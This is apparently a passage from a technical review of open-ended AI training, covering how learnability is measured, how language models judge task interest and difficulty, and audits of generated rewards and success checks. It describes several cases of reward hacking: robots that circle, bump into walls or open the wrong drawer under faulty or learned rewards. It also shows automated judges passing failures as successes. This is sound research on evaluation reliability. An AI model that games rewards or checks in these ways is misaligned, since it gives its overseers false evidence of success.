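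The training improved two seven-billion-parameter models by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although all their puzzles were about code. Zhao and colleagues also report better average results across mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. These results come from the whole method, including the practice in solving puzzles, so they don't show how much the proposal reward contributed.

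### Measured and predicted learnability

A measured success rate reflects what this particular agent can do, which a model can only infer from a description. But a measurement based on only a few attempts can easily miss a useful task. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and Absolute Zero would then treat the puzzle as unsolvable. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Running that many attempts is practical when the policies are short programs, as in COvolve's mazes, but less so when each attempt involves a large model or a slow simulation.

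Measurements also go out of date as the learner trains. In Eurekaverse, GPT-4o uses results from the end of one round to write courses for the next, and the policies train on those courses for 2,000 updates. Absolute Zero has a shorter delay because the model attempts each new puzzle just before training on it. Learning progress takes longer to measure than a success rate because it requires at least two measurements with training in between.

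A prediction avoids most of this computation and delay. It can come from a language model, as in OMNI-EPIC, or from a predictor trained on the agent's own results. MAGELLAN (2025) predicts learning progress. In principle, such a predictor could learn from the tasks an agent has practised and estimate its progress on similar ones without further attempts. It would be least reliable on tasks unlike any the agent has tried, which are the ones an open-ended generator is supposed to produce.

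In practice the two approaches overlap. A generator that receives success rates still has to predict what the agent will learn from the next task, and better measurements only give it better information for that prediction.

The systems also rely on other safeguards against the defects that success rates don't reveal:

| System | Protection against unsolvable tasks | Protection against redundant tasks | Who or what defines success |
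|---|---|---|---|
| Eurekaverse | Height limits, and easier courses after poor results | A request for courses unlike earlier ones | People |
| Dreaming in Code | The generator doesn't build on levels with low success rates | Success rates in the original game | The game's own achievements, from which the generator selects |
| COvolve | Route checks in two of the three domains | Preference for environments that stored policies can't solve | People |
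| RLVE | Levels that start easy and rise with success | People's choice of environments | Programs written by people |
| Absolute Zero | No reward if every attempt fails | A request for puzzles unlike past examples | Python, by running the proposed program |

A system can use success rates to tell whether a new task is redundant only if it also tests older policies on that task or compares the agent's results with a fixed target.

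Degenerate rewards cause little trouble in these experiments because, as the last column shows, all five systems use either a basic test of success written by people or a correct answer computed by a program. The generator therefore has much less opportunity to write a faulty check. OMNI-EPIC's generator has that opportunity with every task, and a predictor trained on the results of a faulty check would learn to recommend more tasks with the same fault.

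## Comparisons of model and human judgments of interest and difficulty

Studies can also test a judge by comparing a model's ratings with people's ratings of the same items. These comparisons can test OMNI's assumption that a language model shares people's sense of what is interesting. OMNI's oracle judge could not test this, and neither could OMNI-EPIC's user study, which was about success rather than interest. None of the comparison studies trained an agent, so they can't show whether tasks people find interesting also teach an agent more. Most used maths problems, photographs or exam questions, so they provide little direct evidence about training environments. Their models all date from 2025 or earlier.

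### Mathematics problems

For *A Matter of Interest*, 63 people with college experience of mathematics each rated the interest and difficulty of ten problems from 0 to 100, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. The full set had 18 problems: eight based on American school competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was the sum 28 + 13. Twelve models from five families rated the same problems 20 times each.

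Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. On interest, R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers split the people at random into two groups, the R² between the groups was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the two groups agreed with each other. (Averages from half the people are noisier than averages from all of them, so a perfect model could score well above 0.72.)

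The Mistral models matched people best on interest, but most of them did worse than other families on difficulty. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did poorly on both. OMNI-EPIC uses one model to judge novelty and ease in a single decision, but a model that is good at judging one may be bad at judging the other.

An R² of 0.78 is high, but it comes from only 18 problems, eight of which are variants of another eight. The problems also include a sum that nearly everyone finds dull, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

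The design also doesn't test whether a problem becomes less interesting after someone has seen a similar one, because each participant received either a problem or its variant, never both. One pair consists of 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101 and the same kind of expression with larger numbers. Someone who sees only the second might find it as interesting as others find the first, but a judge in open-ended training has to decide whether the second is still interesting once the agent has learned the first.

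R² can also be high when a model's ratings are all 20 points too high, but a judge that accepts every task rated above 50 would then accept many boring ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared the full sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. If half the people rate a problem 20 and half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but a distance of 30.

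In ratings of interest, the distance between two groups of people averaged 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from people, and the other eleven were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away. Mistral 7B's result depended partly on randomness in its answers. Its distance rose to 19.0 when the researchers made its answers more predictable by lowering the sampling temperature. Pooling the ratings of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.1.

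The mismatch in spread between model and human judgments probably matters less for a curriculum than an error in the average, because the system needs only one judgment per task. But a model whose judgments vary too little will keep rejecting the same unusual tasks, including those that a sizeable minority of people would have chosen.

The most relevant result for open-ended training comes from a smaller follow-up, in which 30 people rated problems written by three of the models. The highest correlation between a model's judgments and these ratings was 0.336 (an R² of about 0.11), which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had already removed invalid problems by hand, including those with no correct answer, so the models' task was easier than judging a generator's raw output.

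People's reasons for finding a problem interesting may not suit an agent either. In a separate survey of 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the most common reasons included a simple, elegant statement and an elegant solution, but an elegant description doesn't make a task more useful for training a robot.

### When interest follows difficulty

Mishra and colleagues also found that models' ratings of interest and difficulty usually rise and fall together. At the higher temperature, ten of the twelve models had an R² of at least 0.86, whereas individual participants averaged 0.47. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers averaged each model's 20 responses before calculating its R², while the human figure comes from single ratings. Averaging removes noise that would lower the correlation. Still, an R² of 0.9 means that difficulty accounts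 for nine-tenths of the variation in a model's interest ratings, leaving little for novelty or usefulness to explain.

Suppose a judge like this chooses tasks for a robot that has learned to cross a bridge with nine gaps:

| Proposed task | Difficulty | What it would teach | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gentle ramp, the first slope the robot has met | Low | A new skill | Boring |
| The same bridge with ten gaps | Slightly higher than before | Almost nothing | Interesting |
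| A gap wider than the robot can jump | Impossible | Nothing | Very interesting |

Training would expose only the last of these mistakes. The bridge with ten gaps would enter the archive as a success, and the robot would never try the ramp. Over many rounds, the judge would push the curriculum towards harder tasks, much like the version of Eurekaverse without feedback.

Such a judge would also add little to a system that already measures success rates, because its judgments of interest would mostly reflect difficulty.

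However, these ratings come from competition mathematics, where difficulty is part of the appeal, and nobody appears to have measured the relationship between difficulty and interest for robot tasks. A prompt can also weaken this relationship. In OMNI's Crafter experiment, GPT-3 rejected "collect 7 wood", although it is harder than "collect wood", because its prompt included worked examples in which such repeats were labelled boring.

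### Photographs

*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) compared human judgments of interest with those of GPT-4o, the model that judges tasks in OMNI-EPIC. The study asked five online workers about each of 1,000 everyday photographs from Flickr, "Is this image interesting to you?" The workers and GPT-4o both said yes to almost every image. They agreed on 92.9% of the images, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o shares human judgments, because Llama 3.2 agreed with people on 97.1% by calling nearly every image interesting.

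Abdullahu and Grabner suspect that people and models, when asked whether a photograph is interesting, look for something interesting in it. OMNI-EPIC's judge also answers a yes-or-no question, and it rarely rejected a task. It had criteria and past tasks to compare against, so the results on photographs can't explain its verdicts, but they suggest that a yes from GPT-4o is weak evidence that a task is interesting.

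The researchers then switched to asking which of two images was more interesting, using 2,500 pairs and five workers per pair. They gave GPT-4o each pair twice, once in each order. In 36% of pairs, it chose whichever image came second both times, so they discarded those pairs.

On the remaining pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 73.8% on the easier pairs, where at least four of the five workers made the same choice, and 56.5% on the rest. The easier pairs made up just over half the pairs. If we count the discarded pairs as coin flips, overall agreement drops to about 60%.

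Simpler measures came fairly close. On the pairs where people largely agreed, choosing the photograph with more Flickr comments matched their judgment 68.0% of the time. The human data may also be noisy, since workers earned one cent per answer and often gave explanations like "nice" or "good". Careless answers would limit how high a model of human taste could score.

The comparison suggests asking a task judge which of two tasks is more interesting, with the pair presented in both orders, instead of whether a single task is interesting. This would take more model calls, but they use little compute compared with training, and an answer that changed with the order would at least show that the verdict was unreliable.

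Abdullahu and Grabner also instructed GPT-4o to answer as people of different genders, continents and ages. On the 116 pairs left after removing those with the order problem, it made the same choices under all eight descriptions. People in these groups may have similar tastes in everyday photographs, but the model may also have ignored the descriptions. A curriculum judge has to take the point of view of a half-trained robot, which is much stranger than any of those tested here.

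### Predicting what someone else finds hard

Exam questions offer a better test of whether a model can judge difficulty for someone else, because examiners have records of how real candidates did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. It compared the models' estimates with difficulty values from real test-takers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

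| Exam | Questions | Average correlation | Best model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The correlation averaged 0.28 across the four exams. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would order two randomly chosen questions correctly about 59% of the time. GPT-4.1 did best overall at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34, so a stronger problem-solver isn't necessarily a better judge of difficulty.

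The models tended to underestimate difficulty and place most questions within a narrow range. Li and colleagues connect this to the models' own ability. More than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions that were hardest for people. Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging difficulty estimates over several such roles raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to averaging out noise, since no single role helped reliably.

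A judge that underestimates difficulty in the same way would accept tasks that are too hard for the agent, as OMNI-EPIC's judge apparently did when the generator's prompt omitted learnability. Jumping a gap is easy to describe and to code, but that isn't evidence that the robot's legs are strong enough to do it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models gave higher difficulty estimates to questions they themselves got wrong. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the probability that it rated the one it got wrong as harder averaged 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-5 reached 0.67. The researchers conclude that models can't predict their own limitations, but this slightly overstates the result, because the models were shown the correct answers and were estimating difficulty for students. A fairer test would ask a model whether it could solve a question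 before showing it the answer.

The study does not show whether a model can predict the success of a weaker model or a robot. It also gave the models no examples of students' past answers. The prompts in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC do include some of the agent's past tasks, which should help, but how much they help has not been measured.

### Games, before and after play

Games are closer to training environments because they have rules and a way to win. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. In one, the first player can win only with a diagonal row. More than 450 people took part, and about 20 answered each question about each game before anyone had played it. They estimated the chances of a win or a draw, which give the first player's expected result, and rated how fun the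 game would be. Each model answered the same questions 20 times per game.

For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result under optimal play, which let them measure accuracy separately from agreement with people. People's average predictions had an R² of 0.62 with the estimated optimal results, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4 after writing out its reasoning, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 agreed with people less than o3 did. Accuracy matters more if a judge has to predict whether a task is solvable, and scoring judges by their agreement with people could make a better model look worse.

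GPT-5's predictions also changed with the amount of reasoning it did. In one game on a five-by-five board, its average prediction went from −0.63 at the lowest reasoning setting to 1.00 at the highest, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the first player) to 1 (a certain win). A model's judgment of a new environment could likewise depend on how much reasoning it is set to do.

Ratings of fun have no correct answer to be compared with. Models that gave a rating immediately matched people poorly. Those that reasoned first did better, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer to people. Collins and colleagues used o3 to label what six of the models discussed in their reasoning about fun. Each model mentioned challenge in at least 95% of its responses, but novelty in only 48% to 74%. Like the maths ratings, these results suggest that models give difficulty a lot of weight unless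 the prompt directs them to other factors. But a model may mention a factor without relying on it, and o3 labelled each response only once.

The models also relied heavily on comparisons with familiar games. The three models whose full reasoning the researchers could inspect each made such comparisons in more than 90% of their responses about fun, while they played out moves in 11% to 41%. Comparison is a sensible way to spot a game that repeats an existing one, but it is less useful for finding a flaw in new rules, because a game can look like noughts and crosses and still be unwinnable.

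A judge could instead rate a game from a record of someone playing it. Earle's *Research Statement* describes using language and vision-language models to rate generated games this way, but reports no results for it. *MeepleLM*, by Li, Li and colleagues, takes a related approach with a virtual playtester that simulates how different players would experience a board game.

Earle's Autoverse system generates grid-based games and estimates their difficulty from how far ahead a search program has to look to win. As the system evolved harder games, agents trained on the later ones did better in games they hadn't practised. The estimate doesn't require a foundation model's judgment, but it covers only difficulty, not interest.

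Records of play would help a judge most in spotting degenerate rewards, since a video of a bridge task with such a reward would show the robot standing still while its reward rises. The system would have to train the robot at least briefly to produce the video, so the judge could no longer prevent all training on a bad task, but it could still keep the task out of the archive.

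## Audits of generated tasks, rewards and success checks

Without an audit, a bad reward is easy to miss, because the code can run without errors and the agent's score can rise steadily while the agent learns the wrong thing.

Suppose a model writes a task in which a robot must cross a 10-metre bridge. The model rewards forward speed, so the reward at each step is the distance the robot has just covered in the direction it is facing. A separate success check passes the robot once it is 10 metres past the near bank, and the attempt then ends. The robot moves at one metre per second and has one minute to cross.

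| Behaviour | Total reward | Success check | Crosses the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight across | 10 | Pass | Yes |
| Drives in circles on the near bank | 60 | Fail | No |
| Drops off the side and drives along the ground underneath | About 10 | Pass | No |

Circling earns six times as much reward as crossing, so training would probably teach the robot to circle. The success check would mark circling as a failure. Rewarding speed along the bridge would also fix the problem, because the robot would lose on each return the reward it had gained on the way out. Neither safeguard stops the robot from driving under the bridge, since the reward and the check both depend on how far the robot has gone and neither requires it to stay on the bridge.

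### OMNI-EPIC's separate success check

OMNI-EPIC separates reward from success. For the task "run forward", Faldor and colleagues suggest that the success function could test whether the robot has passed a certain position, while the reward could encourage speed and natural leg movements to help the robot learn.

They argue that the success function is harder to exploit because the agent never trains on it. This holds for the circling robot, but a robot can still pass the success check through a loophole by accident, or because the reward has the same loophole, as in the case of the robot under the bridge.

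The check also affects later training, because it determines which tasks enter the archive as successes and which policies the next tasks can start from. Tasks with lenient checks are therefore overrepresented among the recorded successes. Suppose 10 tasks in every 100 have a check that passes almost anything, and the robot actually learns half of the other 90. The archive then records 55 successes, and the 10 faulty tasks make up 18% of them.

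### Three tasks from a run with training

Faldor and colleagues print the task code from the run in which the robot learned 16 tasks. In three consecutive tasks, the reward and the success check share a mistake.

In the clearest case, the robot has to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump from it onto the top of the wall. The success function passes the robot if any part of it touches any part of the wall, so it could pass by driving around the box and bumping into the wall. The reward function counts every new contact with the wall as a jump onto it and gives 10 points each time, so a robot could earn more by bumping into the wall repeatedly than by climbing it once.

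In another task, the robot must knock down a tower of ten one-metre blocks until none is on top of another. The check passes if the highest block is no more than one metre above the lowest. A block resting on another is one metre higher, so the robot can pass with blocks still stacked in pairs. The final bonus in the reward uses the same test.

The tower's reward is also faulty, because the robot earns a point for every time step it stays on the platform, but the attempt ends when the tower is down. Lowering the tower by a metre earns as much as waiting for one second, and the final bonus is worth ten time steps. A robot that leaves three blocks stacked and waits will soon have earned more than one that finishes the job. One version of the generator's prompt includes a rule that an attempt with a survival reward may end only when the robot fails. The task description broke this rule, and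 the code followed the description. The success check would correctly fail the waiting robot, but the archive would then list the task as one the robot couldn't learn, when the fault was in the reward.

The remaining task involves a row of ten tall dominoes. Its reward counts the dominoes moving downwards at that moment, not those that have fallen. The robot therefore gains 10 points when a domino starts to fall and loses 10 when it stops, so the gains and losses nearly cancel over a whole attempt. The success check passes if any domino is moving downwards. If the system ran this check after the dominoes had settled, a robot that had toppled the entire row would fail.

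Three tasks are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and the code shows only what a check would accept, not what the robot did. But these tasks are evidence against treating the success function as an independent test of the reward, because the same model wrote both from the same description and made the same mistake in each.

### The user study

Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people online to test the success checks. Each participant read task descriptions, watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed the tasks. Their answers matched the success checks 72.7% of the time.

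The study doesn't split the disagreements into failed attempts that the check passed and successful attempts that it failed. The first kind, false passes, are more serious for an archive. At 72.7% agreement, there would be six disagreements across the 22 tasks trained in the run above. If all six were false passes, six of the 16 recorded successes would be wrong. If the check was too strict in all six cases, every recorded success would be real, and the robot would have learned six more tasks than the archive shows.

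Agreement of 72.7% is also less impressive than it seems, because most of the verdicts in that run were successes. If people and the check had each marked a random 73% of attempts as successes, they would still have agreed about 60% of the time.

Some of the disagreements may be human errors. Each response took less than a minute, and a viewer can't easily tell from a video whether a robot stopped within two metres of a target. But people are better than the code at detecting a robot driving under a bridge, because they compare its behaviour with the description rather than with a formula.

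### Replacing the code with a model that watches

A vision-language model could make the same comparison, and could also judge tasks that are hard to check in code, such as tidying a room or arranging boxes to look like an elephant. Faldor and colleagues tried this by giving a model the task description, the code and one snapshot per second of the robot's attempt. They instructed the model to answer "failed" when unsure or when the environment made the task impossible. In preliminary tests, for which they give no figures, the models of the time weren't accurate enough, so OMNI-EPIC used code. They expected later models to do better, and SIMA 2 has since used a Gemini model to score attempts.

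Models have improved, but they still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. Each model received an instruction and a recording and decided whether the robot had succeeded. *FailBench* scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

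The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. GPT-4o, which OMNI-EPIC uses to judge interestingness, scored 0.69, although an earlier study measured 0.89 for it on recordings from one robot dataset. The models tested didn't include the strongest of 2026, so the best score may now be higher.

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If the robot really succeeds at 30% of new tasks, about 41% of the successes in the archive will be false, compared with about 11% if it succeeds at 70%. The same detector therefore produces a larger share of false successes when the generator proposes tasks that are too hard.

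Average scores also hide large differences between kinds of task. The models did well when they could judge an attempt by which object had moved, but badly when success depended on details of physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks. Cropping the recording to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

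Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did no better than the general-purpose models they were built from, and three did clearly worse. One of these models, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it answered "failure" for all the failures and 28 of the successes.

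For an archive, the more worrying error is passing a failure as a success. Gemini 3 Flash passed 18 of the 30 staged kitchen failures that make up one of the sources, and 13 in a later run with less random settings. When Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of another strong model, Gemma-4-31B, they found that it often mentioned a reason for doubt and still answered "success". In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The researchers stress that they read only a small share of the errors, and informally, so their reading can't show how common the bias is.

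The recordings all show robot arms working at tabletops, while OMNI-EPIC uses a jumping R2D2. But a bridge task has the same weakness if success depends on whether the robot touched the ground below, because a few snapshots may not show the contact.

A developer can reduce false passes by making the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) trains a robot partly on attempts simulated by a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera would record. It keeps a simulated attempt for training only if a vision-language model, judging whether the attempt succeeded, gives the answer "yes" a probability above a set threshold. This removed many false passes. A strict threshold presumably also discards some successful attempts, which matters little when the system generates 500 attempts per task. It would matter more in OMNI-EPIC, where one verdict decides how a whole training run enters the archive.

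*VLAW* also describes an error that no detector could correct. The researchers replayed 50 real robot actions, 20 of which had failed, in the world model. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. Training it on the robot's own attempts as well reduced this to one. A detector could have judged every frame of the first model's videos correctly and still passed 11 failures, because the model had simulated the wrong outcomes.

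### Training a robot on a model's verdicts

In OMNI-EPIC, the success detector runs after training. If a vision-language model provides the reward instead, the model's mistakes directly affect what the robot learns. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and an instruction.

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained some copies of it on Robometer's scores and others on a reward computed from the simulator's exact record of the drawers. The table shows the change in percentage points.

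| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer's reward barely distinguishes wrong-drawer attempts from successes, but a developer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that it worked. A common test of accuracy would also miss the problem. When one successful and one failed attempt are chosen at random, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this falls to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are attempts in which the robot achieves almost nothing, and Robometer easily distinguishes those from successes.

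The same thing can happen with a perfectly ordinary training method. Many methods raise the reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. In the ideal case, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β lets the policy change more. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well above the outcomes it can replace, even if a real success scores higher still.

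Suppose a robot must cross a red bridge that is next to a blue one. The shares and scores here are invented, attempts with the same outcome get the same score, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Model's score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the red bridge | 20% | 0.80 | 36% |
| Crosses the blue bridge | 20% | 0.75 | 32% |
| Falls or gets stuck | 60% | 0.20 | 32% |

The model ranks the outcomes correctly, but training still makes the agent cross the wrong bridge much more often, because attempts that used to end in a fall now end in crossing either the right bridge or the wrong one.

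Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which one of three cube-stacking arrangements would lead the robot to learn the wrong behaviour. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The drawer result also appeared on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training on Robometer's scores and 24.2% afterwards.

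They also found a repair. The system renders each attempt again with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scores the new video, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9. Generated simulations seem well suited to this because the program has every object's position. But the method depends on correctly identifying which objects the instruction mentions, and a model that misread the instruction could put back the wrong ones.

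Using such a model only as a success detector would keep the agent from training directly on the model's mistakes, but those mistakes would still enter the archive. Robometer's developers recommend a cut-off above which an attempt is ended and counted as successful. In the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts exceeded this cut-off, compared with 73% of real successes.

This may be partly a weakness of specialised reward models. FailBench, by Navasardyan and colleagues, includes a set of recordings in which the failures are a wrong object or a wrong placement. RoboReward-8B scored 0.52 on this set, close to guessing, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79. A general-purpose model might therefore catch more wrong-drawer attempts, but nobody in these studies trained a robot against one to see whether it would keep catching them.

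### A fixed detector and a changing robot

A detector can also become less reliable without any training against it, because a better robot fails in different ways. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. An attempt fails if the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. The vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B judged each attempt from one final image taken by a low camera in front of the tray.

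The researchers first measured false passes on a fixed collection of end states, covering two tasks and four camera positions. Qwen3.8-27B passed about 10% of the failures, and the older, smaller Qwen3-VL-8B passed about 21%. On the tray task with the low camera, Qwen3.8-27B passed no failures. But every hovering cube there was above the tray's rim, and the tray hides the gap under a cube held below the rim. When the researchers tested both positions in the same 40 scenes, the model passed none of the 160 cubes held above the rim and 148 of the 160 held below it.

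They then improved the arm's controller using only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the detector's verdicts did not influence training.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts with a hovering cube that the detector passed | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovering cubes that the detector passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |

The last two rows show that the archive would contain fewer false successes after training, since failures had become rare. But the detector caught a smaller share of the remaining failures, because more of them were below the rim. Part of the shift came from how this particular controller works. Refitting it to all attempts, good and bad, had already raised to 41.4% the share of hovering cubes that the detector passed.

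In open-ended training, the robot and the tasks both change, so a test of the detector on early tasks soon goes out of date. The tray experiment suggests adding deliberate near misses to the test, such as a robot that stops just short of the far bank or crosses just below the bridge deck.

### Generated environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up and change a customer's booking. Checking such tasks should be easier than checking a video, because a program can read the final state of the database. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish environments built from explicit rules, such as code, from those in which a neural network predicts what happens next. The first kind can check success by rule, provided the rules are correct.

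Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that generates such environments to train skills an agent lacks. A language model reads the agent's past attempts and labels each skill in each attempt as present, lacking or not needed. For each skill, the system calculates

gap = share of failed attempts lacking it − share of successful attempts lacking it

counting only attempts that needed the skill. It keeps a skill if the gap is at least 0.20 and the skill is missing from at least 10% of all failed attempts. Suppose 60% of failed attempts lack the skill of finding the right customer record, against 15% of successful ones. The gap is 0.45, so the system trains that skill. If the figures were 70% and 65%, it would drop the skill, since something that nearly every attempt lacks may reflect an ambiguous task instead of a weakness that training can fix.

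This calculation could also help with audits. Kang and colleagues define a skill as something the agent must use to succeed, so no attempt should succeed without a necessary skill. If one appears to, either the label is wrong or the success check passed an attempt it should have failed. Those attempts would be a good place for a human reviewer to start.

A second model then writes an environment for each skill the system keeps. The environment can produce any number of tasks from random seeds, each with a correct solution. The agent earns its reward if it leaves the database in the same final state as the solution does and tells the customer the right result. The database comparison uses hashes, short codes that change if any part of the data changes.

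If the correct solution changes the database, the agent can't earn this reward by doing nothing, which rules out the simplest degenerate rewards. But an exact match can be too strict. If a customer would accept either of two flights and the solution books the earlier one, an agent that books the later one fails. The model also wrote the environment that the solution comes from, so a misunderstanding of the airline's rules could appear in both the task and its answer. Because one program generates all the tasks for a skill, the same mistake would affect thousands of them.

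Training on these environments raised an agent's pass rate on a separate customer-service benchmark by 15.3 percentage points, to 48.2%. The agent must have learned something useful from them, which would have been unlikely if most were broken. But the result can't show how many individual tasks had faults.

### What automatic checks remove

Developers can combine several checks before a generated task reaches the agent, or soon afterwards. Each removes some defects and leaves others.

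| Check | What it can remove | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Tasks that crash | All four defects, if the code runs |
| Running a reference solution | Tasks that the solution can't complete | Trivial and redundant tasks, and rewards with loopholes |
| Repeated attempts by the agent | Tasks it always or never completes | Redundant tasks, and loopholes it sometimes finds |
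| Review by another model | Mismatches between description and code that the reviewer notices | Mistakes that both models make |

A reference solution is strong evidence that a task is solvable if it uses only actions available to the agent. It also shows that the success check accepts one correct attempt. To test whether the check rejects incorrect attempts, developers need attempts that should fail. The simplest is an agent that does nothing, which would expose a reward for standing still within seconds. A script that drives around the box and into the wall would have exposed the loophole in OMNI-EPIC's climbing task. Such scripts are harder to write when the loophole is an unexpected route under a bridge, because developers must first think of the route.

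The share of tasks that the checks discard is a poor measure of the quality of the tasks that remain. Eurekaverse's fixed checks rejected a little under half of its obstacle courses, but a course could pass them and still differ from its description. In the following invented example, the checks discard the same share of tasks from two generators.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tasks that are defective | 40% | 60% |
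| Defective tasks that the checks catch | 80% | 60% |
| Good tasks that the checks wrongly reject | 10% | 5% |
| All tasks discarded | 38% | 38% |
| Surviving tasks that are defective | 13% | 39% |

Only an audit of the surviving tasks can tell the two apart. A small audit is enough for that, but showing that defects are rare takes a larger one. If reviewers examine 30 randomly chosen tasks and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the surviving tasks have a defect they would recognise. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks, and reviewers have to read each one closely enough to notice, for example, the difference between touching a wall and standing on it.

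## Long and large runs in which nobody reviews the tasks

A system that sets tasks continuously soon produces more than anyone will read, so its developers depend on the models' own checks and on tests of the trained agent. *SIMA 2*, from Google DeepMind, describes such a system, in which Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience.

### SIMA 2 in games and worlds new to it

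The agent is a Gemini model, which the developers trained mostly on recordings of people playing games. It receives the screen image and controls a keyboard and mouse. A second Gemini model sets the tasks. A third scores each attempt out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. The score takes account of unnecessary actions as well as completion.

Before any of this self-training, the developers tested the agent in two games they had kept out of its training: ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks. The agent beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each and completed tasks in 26 of MineDojo's 50 categories. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks. Programs judged success from on-screen text in ASKA and from the game's internal state in Minecraft.

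The developers then tried self-training in ASKA and in Genie 3, a neural network that generates a world for the agent to move through.

| Test | Source of the training tasks | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | People | Gemini's score | Tasks with a score above 50 rose from under a quarter to all of them |
| ASKA, progress through the game | Gemini | What the agent built while following people's instructions | A shelter within an hour, much further than before self-training |
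| Genie 3, city scenes used in training | Not stated | Gemini's score | Gains on nearly all tasks, often of 25 points or more |
| Genie 3, natural scenes kept for testing | Not stated | Gemini's score | Gains on most tasks |

The fixed tasks gave the clearest improvement, but people chose those tasks, so the result tests Gemini only as a scorer. The shelter is better evidence about the tasks Gemini set, because the game determines whether a shelter exists. The agent had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu. The task setter received the agent's scores and gave it more practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it. But this is a single demonstration, and a curriculum full of trivial and redundant tasks could also lead to a shelter if it contained enough useful ones.

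Gemini's scores are harder to interpret because the agent had trained on scores from the same model. On the fixed tasks, the agent eventually outscored experienced human players on average. It may have completed the tasks more directly than they did, or it may have learned what Gemini scores highly, as the robot arm did when it opened the wrong drawer. The developers already had programs for checking some ASKA tasks, which could have helped to show which explanation was right, but they report the improvement only in Gemini's scores. An independent check is even harder in Genie 3, because a neural network generates the world frame by frame and there is no separate record of where the objects are.

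People did three kinds of checking. They compared pairs of attempts so the developers could tune the scoring prompt, played the fixed tasks to provide reference scores, and directed the agent through the game. The developers don't report how often the reward model was wrong, how many tasks the task setter produced, how many of those were impossible or repetitive, or whether the tasks became more or less varied over time.
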